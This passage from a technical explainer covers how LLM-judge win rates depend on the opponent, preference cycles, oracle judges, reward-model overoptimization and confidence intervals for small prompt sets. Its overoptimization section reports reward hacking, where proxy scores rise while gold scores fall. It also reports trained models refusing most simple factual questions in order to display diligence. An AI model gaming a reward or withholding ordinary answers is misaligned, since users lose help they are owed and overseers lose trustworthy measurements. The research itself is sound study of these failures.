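Zhang and Ranganath prove that under Bradley–Terry assumptions, the best possible model is the same whichever opponent and whichever $h$ a researcher picks. It always gives an answer with the highest available reward. But the choice of opponent or $h$ can still change which of two imperfect models ranks higher. Suppose a steady model always earns a reward of 0, while an uneven one earns 2 on half the prompts and −2.5 on the other half.

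| Opponent's reward | Win rate of the steady model | Win rate of the uneven model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 48% |
| 3 | 5% | 14% |

Against the strong opponent, the steady model almost never wins, while the uneven one can win on the prompts it answers well. Something like this may explain why the ranking of DPO and supervised fine-tuning reversed between Tsai and colleagues' two opponents, although uneven answers are only one possible cause.

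### When preferences run in cycles

Rankings can depend on the opponent even more if preferences run in a circle. *TAME* (2026), a paper on how a self-improving system should decide which changes to accept, gives an example with three options, each scored in three categories. The options could be three models and the categories three equally common kinds of prompt:

| Kind of prompt | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
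| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Coding | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Summaries | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If the judge always picks the answer with the higher score, B beats A on coding and summaries, C beats B on advice and summaries, and A beats C on advice and coding. Each model wins two-thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one-third with the other, so the ranking depends on which model is the opponent.

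| Opponent | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Win rate of C | Ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 67% | 33% | B, A, C |
| B | 33% | 50% | 67% | C, B, A |
| C | 67% | 33% | 50% | A, C, B |

This judge's preferences are consistent within each prompt. The cycle comes from counting wins across different kinds of prompt, a problem Condorcet described for elections in 1785.

A judge can also produce a cycle among three answers to a single prompt. A judge that tossed coins would do this for 25% of triples, since two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are cycles. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two older judges on the AlpacaEval prompts. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, between 4% and 8% of prompts produced cycles, depending on the three models compared. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share was 21–23%, close to the 25% expected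 from coin tosses.

Newer judges can be less consistent than older ones. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports violation rates on long answers of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

Cycles seem to arise mostly between answers of similar quality. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the judges compared coherence, only 0.8–4.1% of triples were cycles, but a third to a half of the documents had at least one. Eight summaries make 56 triples, so even a low rate of cycles will often produce at least one in a document. Gupta and Kumar also tried ranking methods designed to remove cycles, but none consistently agreed better with human rankings than plain win rates did.

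Some apparent cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, come from the order in which the judge sees the answers. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, counted only triples in which the judge picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. In four of their eight settings, none of these triples were cycles, and in the other four at most 1.7% were. But in the settings with the strongest order effects, only 117 to 161 of the 800 triples passed this filter, so sensitivity to order was a much bigger problem for these judges than cyclic preferences.

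The more answers a judge compares, the more likely a cycle becomes. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) tested judges on 100 prompts with varying numbers of answers from the same model. With enough answers per prompt, cycles were frequent, and sometimes no answer beat all the others. Judging each checklist item separately reduced both problems without removing them. Cycles are therefore a concern for methods like Best-of-Nash, which choose among 64 answers per prompt, enough to form 41,664 triples.

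Cycles mostly disappear from average win rates. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models in all possible pairs and found no cycle among the averages, but they found smaller departures from the Bradley–Terry model. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o split their comparisons evenly, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, GPT-4 Turbo should have beaten Claude 3 Opus at the same rate, but it won 72% of the time. Gaps this small can reorder closely matched models when the opponent changes.

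### How often, but not by how much

A win counts as 1 whether the better answer is slightly clearer or saves the user from a serious mistake. Suppose an old model scores 0.6 on all three kinds of prompt in the example above, while a new one scores 0.65 on two and 0.1 on the third. The new model wins 67% of comparisons, even though its average score is 0.47 and the old model's is 0.6.

Averaging the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts only partly helps. A preference probability reflects how sure a judge is, or how many people agree, and people can agree about very small differences. Almost everyone would prefer a letter without a typo to the same letter with one, while two very different essays might split opinion evenly.

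Average reward has the same limitation. Zhang and Ranganath note that, under the Bradley–Terry model, it equals a kind of win rate plus a constant, where $h$ is the log odds. It gives a 99% preference more weight than a 60% preference, but the size of a gap in reward still comes from how consistently raters choose, so the typo would count as a large gap.

*TAME* compares average quality scores instead of counting wins. This also prevents cycles, since a score that has to rise with every accepted change can never return to an earlier value. But the scores must then mean the same thing on every prompt, and researchers turned to comparisons because that is difficult to achieve.

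### Judges that define the truth

Researchers call a judge an "oracle" in two situations. In a simulation, the judge's verdicts are true by definition, because the experiment tests how well a method learns the judge's preferences. In an ordinary evaluation, the judge stands in for people and can be wrong about what they prefer. Xu and colleagues use the word in this looser sense for an "oracle model" that judges answers on tests such as AlpacaEval.

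In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) tested whether developers could manage with less human feedback if they chose more carefully which pairs of answers to show to raters. Testing this with people would have taken tens of thousands of ratings, so they built a simulated rater. It used an oracle reward model, which was based on Google's Gemini Pro and trained on human preference data. For each pair, the oracle scored both answers, the Bradley–Terry formula turned the scores into the probability that the first answer would be preferred, and a random draw with that probability gave the verdict.

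The learning system had access only to these verdicts. It used them to train a reward model, built on the much smaller Gemini Nano, and used that model to pick the best of 100 Gemini Nano answers to each test prompt. Dwaracherla and colleagues compared these picks with ordinary Gemini Nano answers and averaged the oracle's probabilities over 2,048 prompts to get a win rate. The most efficient strategy was to show the rater two answers that each had some chance of being the best. With about a tenth as many comparisons, it matched the win rate that random pairs reached with 30,000.

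Because the oracle both supplies the feedback and scores the result, the win rate measures what the system was supposed to learn, apart from sampling error. The oracle agreed with about 75% of human choices on held-out data, which would cast doubt on the win rate in an ordinary evaluation. Here it bears on whether the saving would carry over to real raters. The simulated raters also follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, so they never have cyclic preferences, while real people may.

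An oracle also allows some experiments that human raters don't. In tests by Zhang and Ranganath, RLHF raised the win rate by less than their theory predicted. One possible reason was that the reward model had learned the preferences imperfectly. They had trained an oracle judge to label all the data, so they could test this by replacing the reward model with the oracle. The results got even worse, which suggests that the reward model's errors were not the main problem.

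### How a proxy score can rise while the gold score falls

In practice, developers optimize a model for a proxy of true human preferences, a reward model trained on a limited number of human choices. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used an oracle to study what happens when a model is optimized too far against such a proxy. Their oracle was a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers in place of people. They trained smaller proxies on these labels, then optimized a language model against each proxy while tracking both scores. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

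For best-of-N selection, they found that the gain in gold score follows the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimized model has moved from its starting point. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance nothing is left of it. For reinforcement learning, the formula has $\log d$ in place of $d$ inside the brackets.

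Part of the explanation is that selection favors answers whose errors raise their proxy score. We can treat the proxy score as the gold score plus a random error. The answer with the highest proxy score will usually have both a high gold score and an error in its favor. If gold scores and errors both follow a normal distribution with the same spread, an answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy has an expected gold score only 1 point above average. The gold score therefore still rises, but more slowly than the proxy score.

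The gold score falls only if the proxy's errors get worse as optimization continues. A proxy is trained on ordinary answers, and the more detailed of these may usually be better. It may therefore keep rewarding extra detail well past the point where it helps. The harder a developer optimizes, the more the answers differ from those the proxy was trained on, and the less reliable its scores become.

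Optimizing against an imperfect proxy doesn't necessarily make answers worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks answers perfectly, so choosing the highest-scoring answer does no harm. Errors become harmful when they favor some kinds of answer over others that are just as good.

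The pattern still occurs in recent work. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model trained with rewards from a checklist and tested on medical questions from a different source. Its gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and had declined by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

More preference data allows more optimization, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

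$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once the data are the bottleneck, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

Two papers from October 2026 use frozen gold evaluators to study these effects in more detail. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, define true quality as the average score of two gold reward models, and calculate how much of the proxy's gain this measure doesn't support:

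$$1-\frac{\text{gain in gold score}}{\text{gain in proxy score}}.$$

If the proxy score rises by 2 standard deviations and the gold score by 0.8, the gold score fails to match 60% of the proxy's gain. After reinforcement learning, this share was between 41% and 66%. The gold score levelled off instead of collapsing, which the paper attributes to the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

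The average scores hid large changes in behavior. Wang and colleagues trained two language models against a proxy that favored displays of diligence. After training, the share of simple factual questions left unanswered rose from 10% to 67% for one model and from 21% to 98% for the other. The models typically explained how to look up the answer instead.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) uses a language model with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes on short stories, as its gold evaluator. This evaluator labelled pairs of stories to train smaller judges, which then supplied the preferences for training story-writing models. On a fixed set of stories, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold evaluator more often than judges that answered immediately. Yet in seven of eight settings, the story-writing models trained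 with judges that answered immediately reached a higher peak rating from the gold evaluator. One model trained with a reasoning judge fell from 803 to 501 gold Elo points, which means that the gold evaluator would prefer the earlier version's stories about 85% of the time.

These results show how highly the gold evaluator rates stories from models trained with each kind of judge, but not whether readers would agree with those ratings. The gold evaluator matched 79% of the vote-based labels on stories written by people, but Raychev and colleagues had no such check on the stories their models wrote. In one setting, 94% of the highly rated stories from a model trained with an immediate-answer judge had the same opening line, which a human reader would probably notice.

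### Judges that stand in for people

An ordinary evaluation has no gold score to check the judge against. A model judge's win rate is direct evidence of which answers that judge prefers. To draw conclusions about what people prefer, a researcher needs separate evidence that people and the judge agree on the kind of answers being compared.

An evaluator that serves as the truth in one experiment may be unfit for that role in another if the model is trained on its scores. Wang and colleagues added audits to the training. For a small random share of answers, they replaced the proxy's reward with the gold score and subtracted a penalty if the proxy's score had been much higher. Because the language model was now trained partly on gold scores, a higher gold score might only have meant that it had learned to score well on the gold models. For these runs, they therefore relied mainly on win rates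 from two Gemma 4 judges that had played no part in training. With 2% of answers audited and heavy penalties, the share of the proxy's gain that the gold scores did not support halved, from 41% to 20%. The win rate over the starting model hardly changed, from 66.6% to 67.2%, so the gold scores alone would have made the audits look far more successful.

Raychev and colleagues also tried an outside judge, a larger model with 235 billion parameters. On 80 prompts, they used it to compare the best stories from writers trained with the two kinds of judge. The side that the gold evaluator had favored won 42 times (52.5%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 63%), so the check neither confirms nor refutes the gold ranking. The outside judge and the gold evaluator are also both Qwen3 models, so they could share some preferences.

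Sometimes researchers treat an ordinary judge as the gold standard because they have nothing better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) looked for over-optimization in DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's win rate in place of a gold score. The formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well. This is good evidence that too much DPO training can produce answers that GPT-4 picks less often, but people's preference for the answers may have started to decline at a different point in training.

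In the running example, a preference model selects the answers and a separate judge scores them. If choosing among 64 answers mainly exploited the preference model's errors, the judge's win rate could reveal this, provided the judge doesn't make the same errors. If a method learns from the judge's own verdicts, the win rate no longer provides this check, because the judge has become the proxy.

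## The sampling error of one win rate on about a hundred prompts

A win rate on 100 prompts has a sampling error even when the judge's preferences are exactly the ones a researcher cares about. Researchers can calculate the typical size of this error from a single set of verdicts.

### Deriving the standard error

Suppose every comparison ends in a win, which counts as 1, or a loss, which counts as 0, and the true win rate is $p$. A win then lies $1-p$ above the average, and a loss lies $p$ below it. Wins have probability $p$ and losses $1-p$, so the average squared distance of one verdict from the true win rate (its variance) is

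$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p).$$

If the prompts are independent of each other, their variances add up, so the number of wins on $n$ prompts has variance $np(1-p)$. Turning that number into a win rate means dividing it by $n$, which divides the variance by $n^2$. The standard error is the square root of the result:

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The true $p$ is unknown, so researchers use the measured win rate instead. The standard error is largest at a win rate of 50% and changes little over the middle of the range. With 100 prompts, it is 5.0 percentage points at a win rate of 50%, 4.6 at 70% and 3.0 at 90%.

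| Prompts | Standard error at 50% | 95% interval | Test of about this size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.1 points | ±17.9 points | a small pilot |
| 80 | 5.6 points | ±11.0 points | MT-Bench |
| 100 | 5.0 points | ±9.8 points | Hosseini and colleagues |
| 200 | 3.5 points | ±6.9 points | *PLC-DPO* |
| 500 | 2.2 points | ±4.4 points | Arena-Hard |
| 805 | 1.8 points | ±3.5 points | AlpacaEval |
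| 2,000 | 1.1 points | ±2.2 points | Dwaracherla and colleagues |

In the running example, Best-of-Nash scored 68.8% on HelpSteer2. The formula gives a standard error of 4.6 points and a 95% interval from 60% to 78%. The interval is entirely above 50%, which is enough to conclude that the judge prefers the method's answers to the reference answers more often than not, but it is too wide to tell whether the judge does so on 60% of prompts or on more than 75%.

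The calculation treats the prompts as a random sample from a much larger population. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explicitly assumes that the test's questions were drawn from an unlimited supply. If someone picked the prompts by hand, it is less clear which population the interval describes.

### Ties and preference probabilities

When scores can take values other than 0 and 1, the standard error comes from the sample variance, which measures how much the scores actually vary:

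$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\bar s)^2}.$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on prompt $i$, and $\bar s$ is the average score, which is the win rate. For plain wins and losses, this formula gives almost the same result as the first one.

Ties make the standard error smaller, because a score of one half usually lies closer to the average than a 0 or a 1 does. If a share $t$ of the prompts ends in ties, the variance of one score is

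$$\bar s(1-\bar s)-\frac{t}{4}.$$

In Hosseini and colleagues' experiment with the small Qwen model, Best-of-Nash scored 50.5%, and 43% of its comparisons were draws. With 100 prompts, the standard error is therefore 3.8 points instead of the 5.0 it would be without draws.

Counting ties lowers the standard error, but this doesn't make it easier to tell whether a model is better than its opponent, because ties also pull the win rate towards 50%. Without the ties, the same results give a win rate of 50.9% on 57 prompts, with a standard error of 6.6 points. The lead over 50% and the standard error both grow by the same factor, so the lead is 0.13 standard errors with or without ties.

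Draws from running the judge in both orders do make the comparison more precise, because they lower the standard error without changing the expected win rate. In the earlier example, with 30 such draws in 100 prompts, the standard error at a win rate of 50% falls from 5.0 to 4.2 points.

Preference probabilities, such as those that AlpacaEval 2.0 records, have a similar effect to ties. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, so the variance of such scores can't exceed $\bar s(1-\bar s)$. In the earlier example, the judge's average probability was 37% and its hard win rate was 60%. On 100 prompts with the same pattern, their standard errors would be 2.2 and 4.9 points, respectively. The average probability has the smaller error, but it doesn't estimate how often the model wins.

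Using the win-or-loss formula for fractional scores overstates the error. Miller points out that Meta's Llama 3 technical report did this throughout, so some of its intervals are probably too wide.

### When the usual interval fails

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured win rate. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a normal distribution. The approximation is poor when there are few prompts or when the win rate is close to 0% or 100%.

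The normal interval is unreliable near 100% partly because its standard error depends on the measured win rate. If a model wins all 100 comparisons, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though a model with a true win rate of 98% would win all 100 about 13% of the time. The normal curve is also symmetric, while the real distribution near 100% has a long tail only on the lower side. With 97, 98 or 99 wins in 100, the upper end of the normal interval is above 100%.

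The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, handles both problems by calculating the standard error at each possible true win rate instead of at the measured one. It contains every $p$ that lies within 1.96 of these standard errors of the measured rate $\hat p$. Solving for $p$ gives

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\;\pm\;\frac{z}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

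The first term, the center of the interval, is the win rate after adding about four imaginary prompts, half of them wins. For 95 wins in 100, the center is (95 + 1.92) / (100 + 3.84), or 93.3%, and the interval extends 4.5 points to either side.

The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower end is the win rate at which the probability of 95 or more wins is 2.5%, and its upper end is the win rate at which the probability of 95 or fewer wins is 2.5%. This guarantees that at least 95% of such intervals contain the true win rate, but they are usually wider than necessary.

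A Bayesian interval starts from an assumption about which win rates are plausible, for example that all are equally likely. Under that assumption, after $W$ wins and $L$ losses, the true win rate has a beta distribution with parameters $W+1$ and $L+1$, and the interval covers the middle 95% of that distribution. If you accept the starting assumption, the true win rate has a 95% probability of lying in this interval, which an ordinary confidence interval doesn't let you say about any single result.

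| Method | 60 wins in 100 | 95 wins in 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 50.4–69.6% | 90.7–99.3% |
| Wilson | 50.2–69.1% | 88.8–97.8% |
| Exact | 49.7–69.7% | 88.7–98.4% |
| Bayesian | 50.2–69.1% | 88.8–97.8% |

For 60 wins, the four intervals differ by less than a percentage point at either end. But only the exact interval includes 50%, so a researcher who chose the method after seeing the result could choose whether to call it significant. For 95 wins, the lower end of the normal interval is about two points higher than the others.

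Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on simulated results with known success rates. They drew 100 success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), making 80,000 datasets in all. They measured each method's coverage, which is the share of its intervals that contained the true rate.

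With 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which estimate sampling error by repeatedly redrawing from the data, also contained it too rarely. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their target coverage even on the smallest datasets, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend using one of these two.

Coverage of 92.5% is what you would expect from an interval of 1.78 standard errors instead of 1.96, so the normal intervals were about 10% too narrow. This figure is an average over all true success rates, including very high and very low ones. Exact calculations with the binomial distribution show how much the coverage of a normal 95% interval depends on the true win rate:

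| Prompts | True win rate 50% | True win rate 90% | True win rate 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 89% | 65% | 40% |
| 30 | 96% | 81% | 78% |
| 100 | 94% | 93% | 88% |

On 100 prompts, the failure is minor unless a model wins or loses nearly every comparison. On ten prompts it can be severe, and researchers report results on sets that small when they break a test down by topic. MT-Bench, for example, divides its 80 prompts into eight categories of about ten prompts each.

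Miller recommends the normal interval. The central limit theorem applies to any score with a finite variance when there are many questions. A reader can calculate the interval from two published numbers. Miller also considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average.

The disagreement is smaller than the title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper suggests. They accept normal intervals for tests with thousands of questions and deliberately avoid naming a size at which such intervals become safe. They mainly argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use, do no worse on large tests and do much better on small ones.

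The Wilson and beta formulas allow only wins and losses, while Miller's formula also works for ties and probabilities. A Bayesian interval can allow for ties if it models wins, ties and losses as three outcomes, as Bowyer and colleagues do with four outcomes for another measure. For a win rate between 20% and 80% on 100 prompts, the choice of interval hardly matters. For more extreme rates and for breakdowns by category, researchers should avoid the normal interval.

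### Prompts, answers and the judge

The measured win rate can be off for three reasons. The prompts may happen to suit the tested model, the model may happen to answer them better or worse than usual, and the judge may give different verdicts on the same two answers.

Miller separates the first source of error from the other two. Let $x_i$ be the average score that the model would get on prompt $i$ if it answered the prompt an unlimited number of times, and let $\sigma_i^2$ be the variance of a single score around that average. If the model answers every prompt $K$ times and the judge compares each answer once, the standard error of the win rate is given by

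$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(x)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right).$$

More prompts reduce both terms, but more answers per prompt reduce only the second.

In Miller's worked example, the probability of success differs from question to question and is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then $\operatorname{Var}(x)$ is 1/12 and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]$ is 1/6, and the variance with $K$ answers is $(1+2/K)/3$ times the variance with one. For 100 prompts, this gives:

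| Answers per prompt | Standard error |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.0 points |
| 2 | 4.1 points |
| 4 | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 3.2 points |
| unlimited | 2.9 points |

With 300 prompts and one answer to each, the standard error is also 2.9 points. Tripling the number of prompts therefore reduces the error as much as sampling an unlimited number of answers to each of the original 100.

Anyone who collects several answers per prompt should average the scores for each prompt before calculating the standard error. Ten answers to each of 100 prompts aren't 1,000 independent results, and treating them that way would give an error of 1.6 points in this example, half the correct value.

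Miller advises against setting the tested model's temperature to 0 to remove the randomness in its answers, because this changes the model under test and may only move the variance from one term to the other. Suppose that at temperature 0 the model always wins on prompts where it used to win more than half the time, and always loses on the rest. In the example above, $\operatorname{Var}(x)$ rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The standard error on 100 prompts is still 5.0 points, and extra answers per prompt no longer reduce it.

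The judge's own randomness needs a separate term. If the judge compares each of the $K$ answers with the opponent's answer $J$ times, then

$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{prompts}}+\frac{V_{\text{answers}}}{K}+\frac{V_{\text{judge}}}{KJ}\right).$$

Researchers can estimate $V_{\text{judge}}$ by running the judge again on the same answers. If the judge picks the tested model with probability $q$, its verdict has variance $q(1-q)$, and two independent verdicts disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$. Without ties, $V_{\text{judge}}$ is therefore half the rate at which repeated verdicts disagree.

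*Pinned and Still Unstable* reports such rates. Four judges, all at temperature 0, each judged the same stored answers ten times. Two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on only 0.13% of Arena-Hard comparisons, while two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagreed on 9.7% of AlpacaEval comparisons. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate was about 5% on both benchmarks. Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical verdicts, probably because cloud services process many requests together and small rounding differences can change which word is most probable.

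A disagreement rate of 5% means $V_{\text{judge}}$ is about 0.025, a tenth of the total variance of 0.25 for a win rate near 50%. On 100 prompts, the judge's randomness alone would typically move the win rate by 1.6 points. Standard errors don't add the way variances do, so removing this randomness would reduce the total standard error only from 5.0 to 4.7 points.

Suppose that the other 0.225 consists of 0.125 for the prompts and 0.1 for the answers, and that a researcher can afford 1,000 verdicts. The standard error depends heavily on how the researcher uses them:

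| Use of 1,000 verdicts | Standard error |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 prompts, one answer each, one verdict each | 1.6 points |
| 100 prompts, ten answers each, one verdict each | 3.7 points |
| 100 prompts, one answer each, ten verdicts each | 4.8 points |

Measurements in *Pinned and Still Unstable* also suggest that prompts matter more than the judge's randomness. The study ranked ten models and checked whether the data were good enough to establish the order of each of the nine neighboring pairs, first ignoring the judge's randomness and then including the randomness of a single run. Across seven combinations of judge and benchmark, prompt sampling alone left between two and seven of the nine pairs too close to call. Including the judge's randomness added one more pair in one combination and none in the other six.

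For Gemini, no model's win rate crossed 50% in any of the ten runs. Individual verdicts changed, but over hundreds of prompts most of the changes cancelled out.

If a judge reports probabilities, using them can remove much of this randomness in one step. When the judge answers with a single letter, recording the probability it gives to that letter has the same effect as averaging a very large number of verdicts drawn at temperature 1. This doesn't work for judges that write out their reasoning first, because the reasoning can differ each time.

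### Repeating the judge's verdicts

Some judges are much less stable at a higher temperature. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to compare pairs of answers to 29 tasks, 50 times for each pair, at the default temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but on eight of the 29 tasks, more than 20% of each judge's verdicts differed from the most common one.

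At temperature 0, the average rate at which one verdict differed from the majority fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. These rates aren't directly comparable with those in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, which measures how often two runs disagree.

The experiment makes the judges look less stable than they would be in many ordinary tests, for two reasons. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs in which both answers were good. The order of the answers also varied at random between trials, so a judge that always preferred the first answer would have split its verdicts evenly. Some of the changed verdicts are therefore due to answer order, and running each pair in both orders would correct for this.

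A single verdict matched the majority of the 50 verdicts about 87% of the time. Reaching 90% took a majority vote over 3 verdicts, and reaching 95% took 11. On the less stable tasks, even 50 were not enough for 95%. Yagubyan recommends at least ten verdicts per question.

That advice makes sense for someone who needs to know which of two particular answers the judge prefers, but it is usually a poor use of money when estimating a win rate. If the judge has a 13.6% chance of departing from its usual verdict on each prompt, $V_{\text{judge}}$ is about 0.12 and its randomness contributes 3.4 points to the standard error on 100 prompts. Collecting eleven verdicts per prompt would then lower the total standard error from 5.0 to about 3.8 points. Collecting the same 1,100 verdicts on 1,100 different prompts would lower it to 1.5.

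Yagubyan also converts the average into a "noise budget" of 13.6 incorrect outcomes per 100 questions and warns that this could reverse close rankings. The warning is fair for very close rankings, but the number is easy to misread. An outcome counts as incorrect if it differs from the judge's majority verdict, regardless of which answer people would prefer. And 13.6 changed verdicts don't move the win rate by 13.6 points, because some favor the tested model and others its opponent.

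Numerical scores can also be unstable. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found low agreement between the scores the same judge gave in different runs.

### Prompts that come in groups

All the formulas so far assume the prompts are independent. A test with ten questions about each of ten documents breaks this assumption, because a model that misunderstands a document may do badly on all ten of its questions. The 100 results contain less information than results from 100 unrelated questions would.

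Statisticians describe the loss with the intraclass correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if results from the same group are no more alike than any others and 1 if they are identical. With $m$ prompts in each group, the variance of the win rate grows by a factor known as the design effect,

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

Suppose 100 prompts form 20 groups of five and $\rho$ is 0.2. The design effect is 1.8, so the standard error at a win rate of 50% rises from 5.0 to 6.7 points, as if there were only 56 independent prompts.

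Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how large the effect can get. The experiment scored a small language model on the share of school mathematics problems it answered correctly. The problems came from templates, with different names and numbers in each version. When the 100 problems came from 100 different templates, the standard deviation of the score across repeated draws was 2.7 points. When they came from ten templates, with ten versions of each, it was 9.2 points. Ordinary 95% intervals didn't get any wider, so their coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

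This is an extreme case, because versions of the same template are nearly the same problem ($\rho$ was about 0.74). Qiu also looked at a benchmark of programming tasks from 12 software projects, where $\rho$ was only about 0.04. Even a correlation this small matters when the groups are large. Taking 40 tasks from two projects instead of choosing them at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points, so the 40 tasks gave only as much precision as about 26 random ones.

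Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which researchers can calculate from the results themselves:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(s_i-\bar s)\Big)^2}.$$

The inner sum adds the deviations from the average within each group $c$. If the results in a group tend to be high or low together, these sums are large, and so is the standard error. If the results are unrelated, positive and negative deviations mostly cancel, and the clustered standard error is close to the ordinary one. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

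The method needs many groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered normal intervals were too narrow on small datasets, and only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage at every size. Qiu tested a bootstrap that redraws whole groups and got 85% coverage with ten templates, but 0% when all the tasks came from one software project, because a single group contains no information about how groups differ.

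Qiu's solution is to estimate $\rho$ beforehand from other data and multiply the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. With ten versions per template, this made the intervals 2.77 times as wide. The correction brought coverage back to between 93% and 98% on the mathematics problems and to about 95% on the programming tasks.

Win-rate tests can have groups too. On MT-Bench, each prompt and its follow-up form a pair. Prompts generated from a few templates or collected from a few users may form much larger groups. A subset of AlpacaEval taken from only one or two of its five source collections would have the same weakness as tasks from one software project. Its confidence interval would describe those collections and would not account for how much the others differ.

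### The error reported for length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval's software reports a standard error for both the raw win rate and the length-controlled one. Tsai and colleagues noticed that the two standard errors mean different things. Their best Llama model had a raw win rate of 48.3% against GPT-4o, with a standard error of 1.76 points, which is what the win-or-loss formula gives for 805 prompts. The standard errors reported for the length-controlled win rates were all 0.26 points or less.

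A standard error of 0.26 points would be remarkably small for the length-controlled score, which uses the same 805 verdicts as the raw win rate. A raw win rate near 50% would need about 37,000 prompts to be that precise.

Tsai and colleagues explain that the smaller number is an error of the regression fit, not a sampling error. A new set of 805 prompts would change the verdicts and the weights that the regression estimates from them. The reported error doesn't include this variation, so they don't use it to compare models.

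The mistake is easy to make because the software labels the number as a standard error. The same Llama model had a length-controlled win rate of 45.3%. Using 0.26 points as the standard error would give a 95% interval of roughly 44.8% to 45.8%. If the sampling error is instead about as large as the raw rate's, the interval is about 42% to 49%.

A researcher could measure the sampling error properly with the bootstrap, which Miller accepts for estimates more complicated than an average. Each round draws 805 prompts at random from the original 805, with repeats allowed, then refits the regression and records the new length-controlled score. After about a thousand rounds, the standard deviation of the recorded scores estimates the standard error. This takes some computing time but no new verdicts from the judge.

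## Telling two alignment methods apart on a small prompt set

Hosseini and colleagues measured win rates of 62.9% for their base model and 73.5% for Best-of-Nash on 100 TLDR prompts. Each win rate has a standard error of between four and five percentage points. The claim that Best-of-Nash improved the model depends on the gap between the two rates, which has its own standard error.

### The standard error of a gap

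If the two win rates came from separate sets of prompts, their errors would be independent and their variances would add up:

$$\text{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2}.$$

On TLDR the two standard errors are at most 4.8 and 4.4 points, so the gap has a standard error of at most about 6.5 points. The gap of 10.6 points is then about 1.6 standard errors, and its 95% interval runs from −2 to 23 points. Two equally good methods would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 10% of the time.

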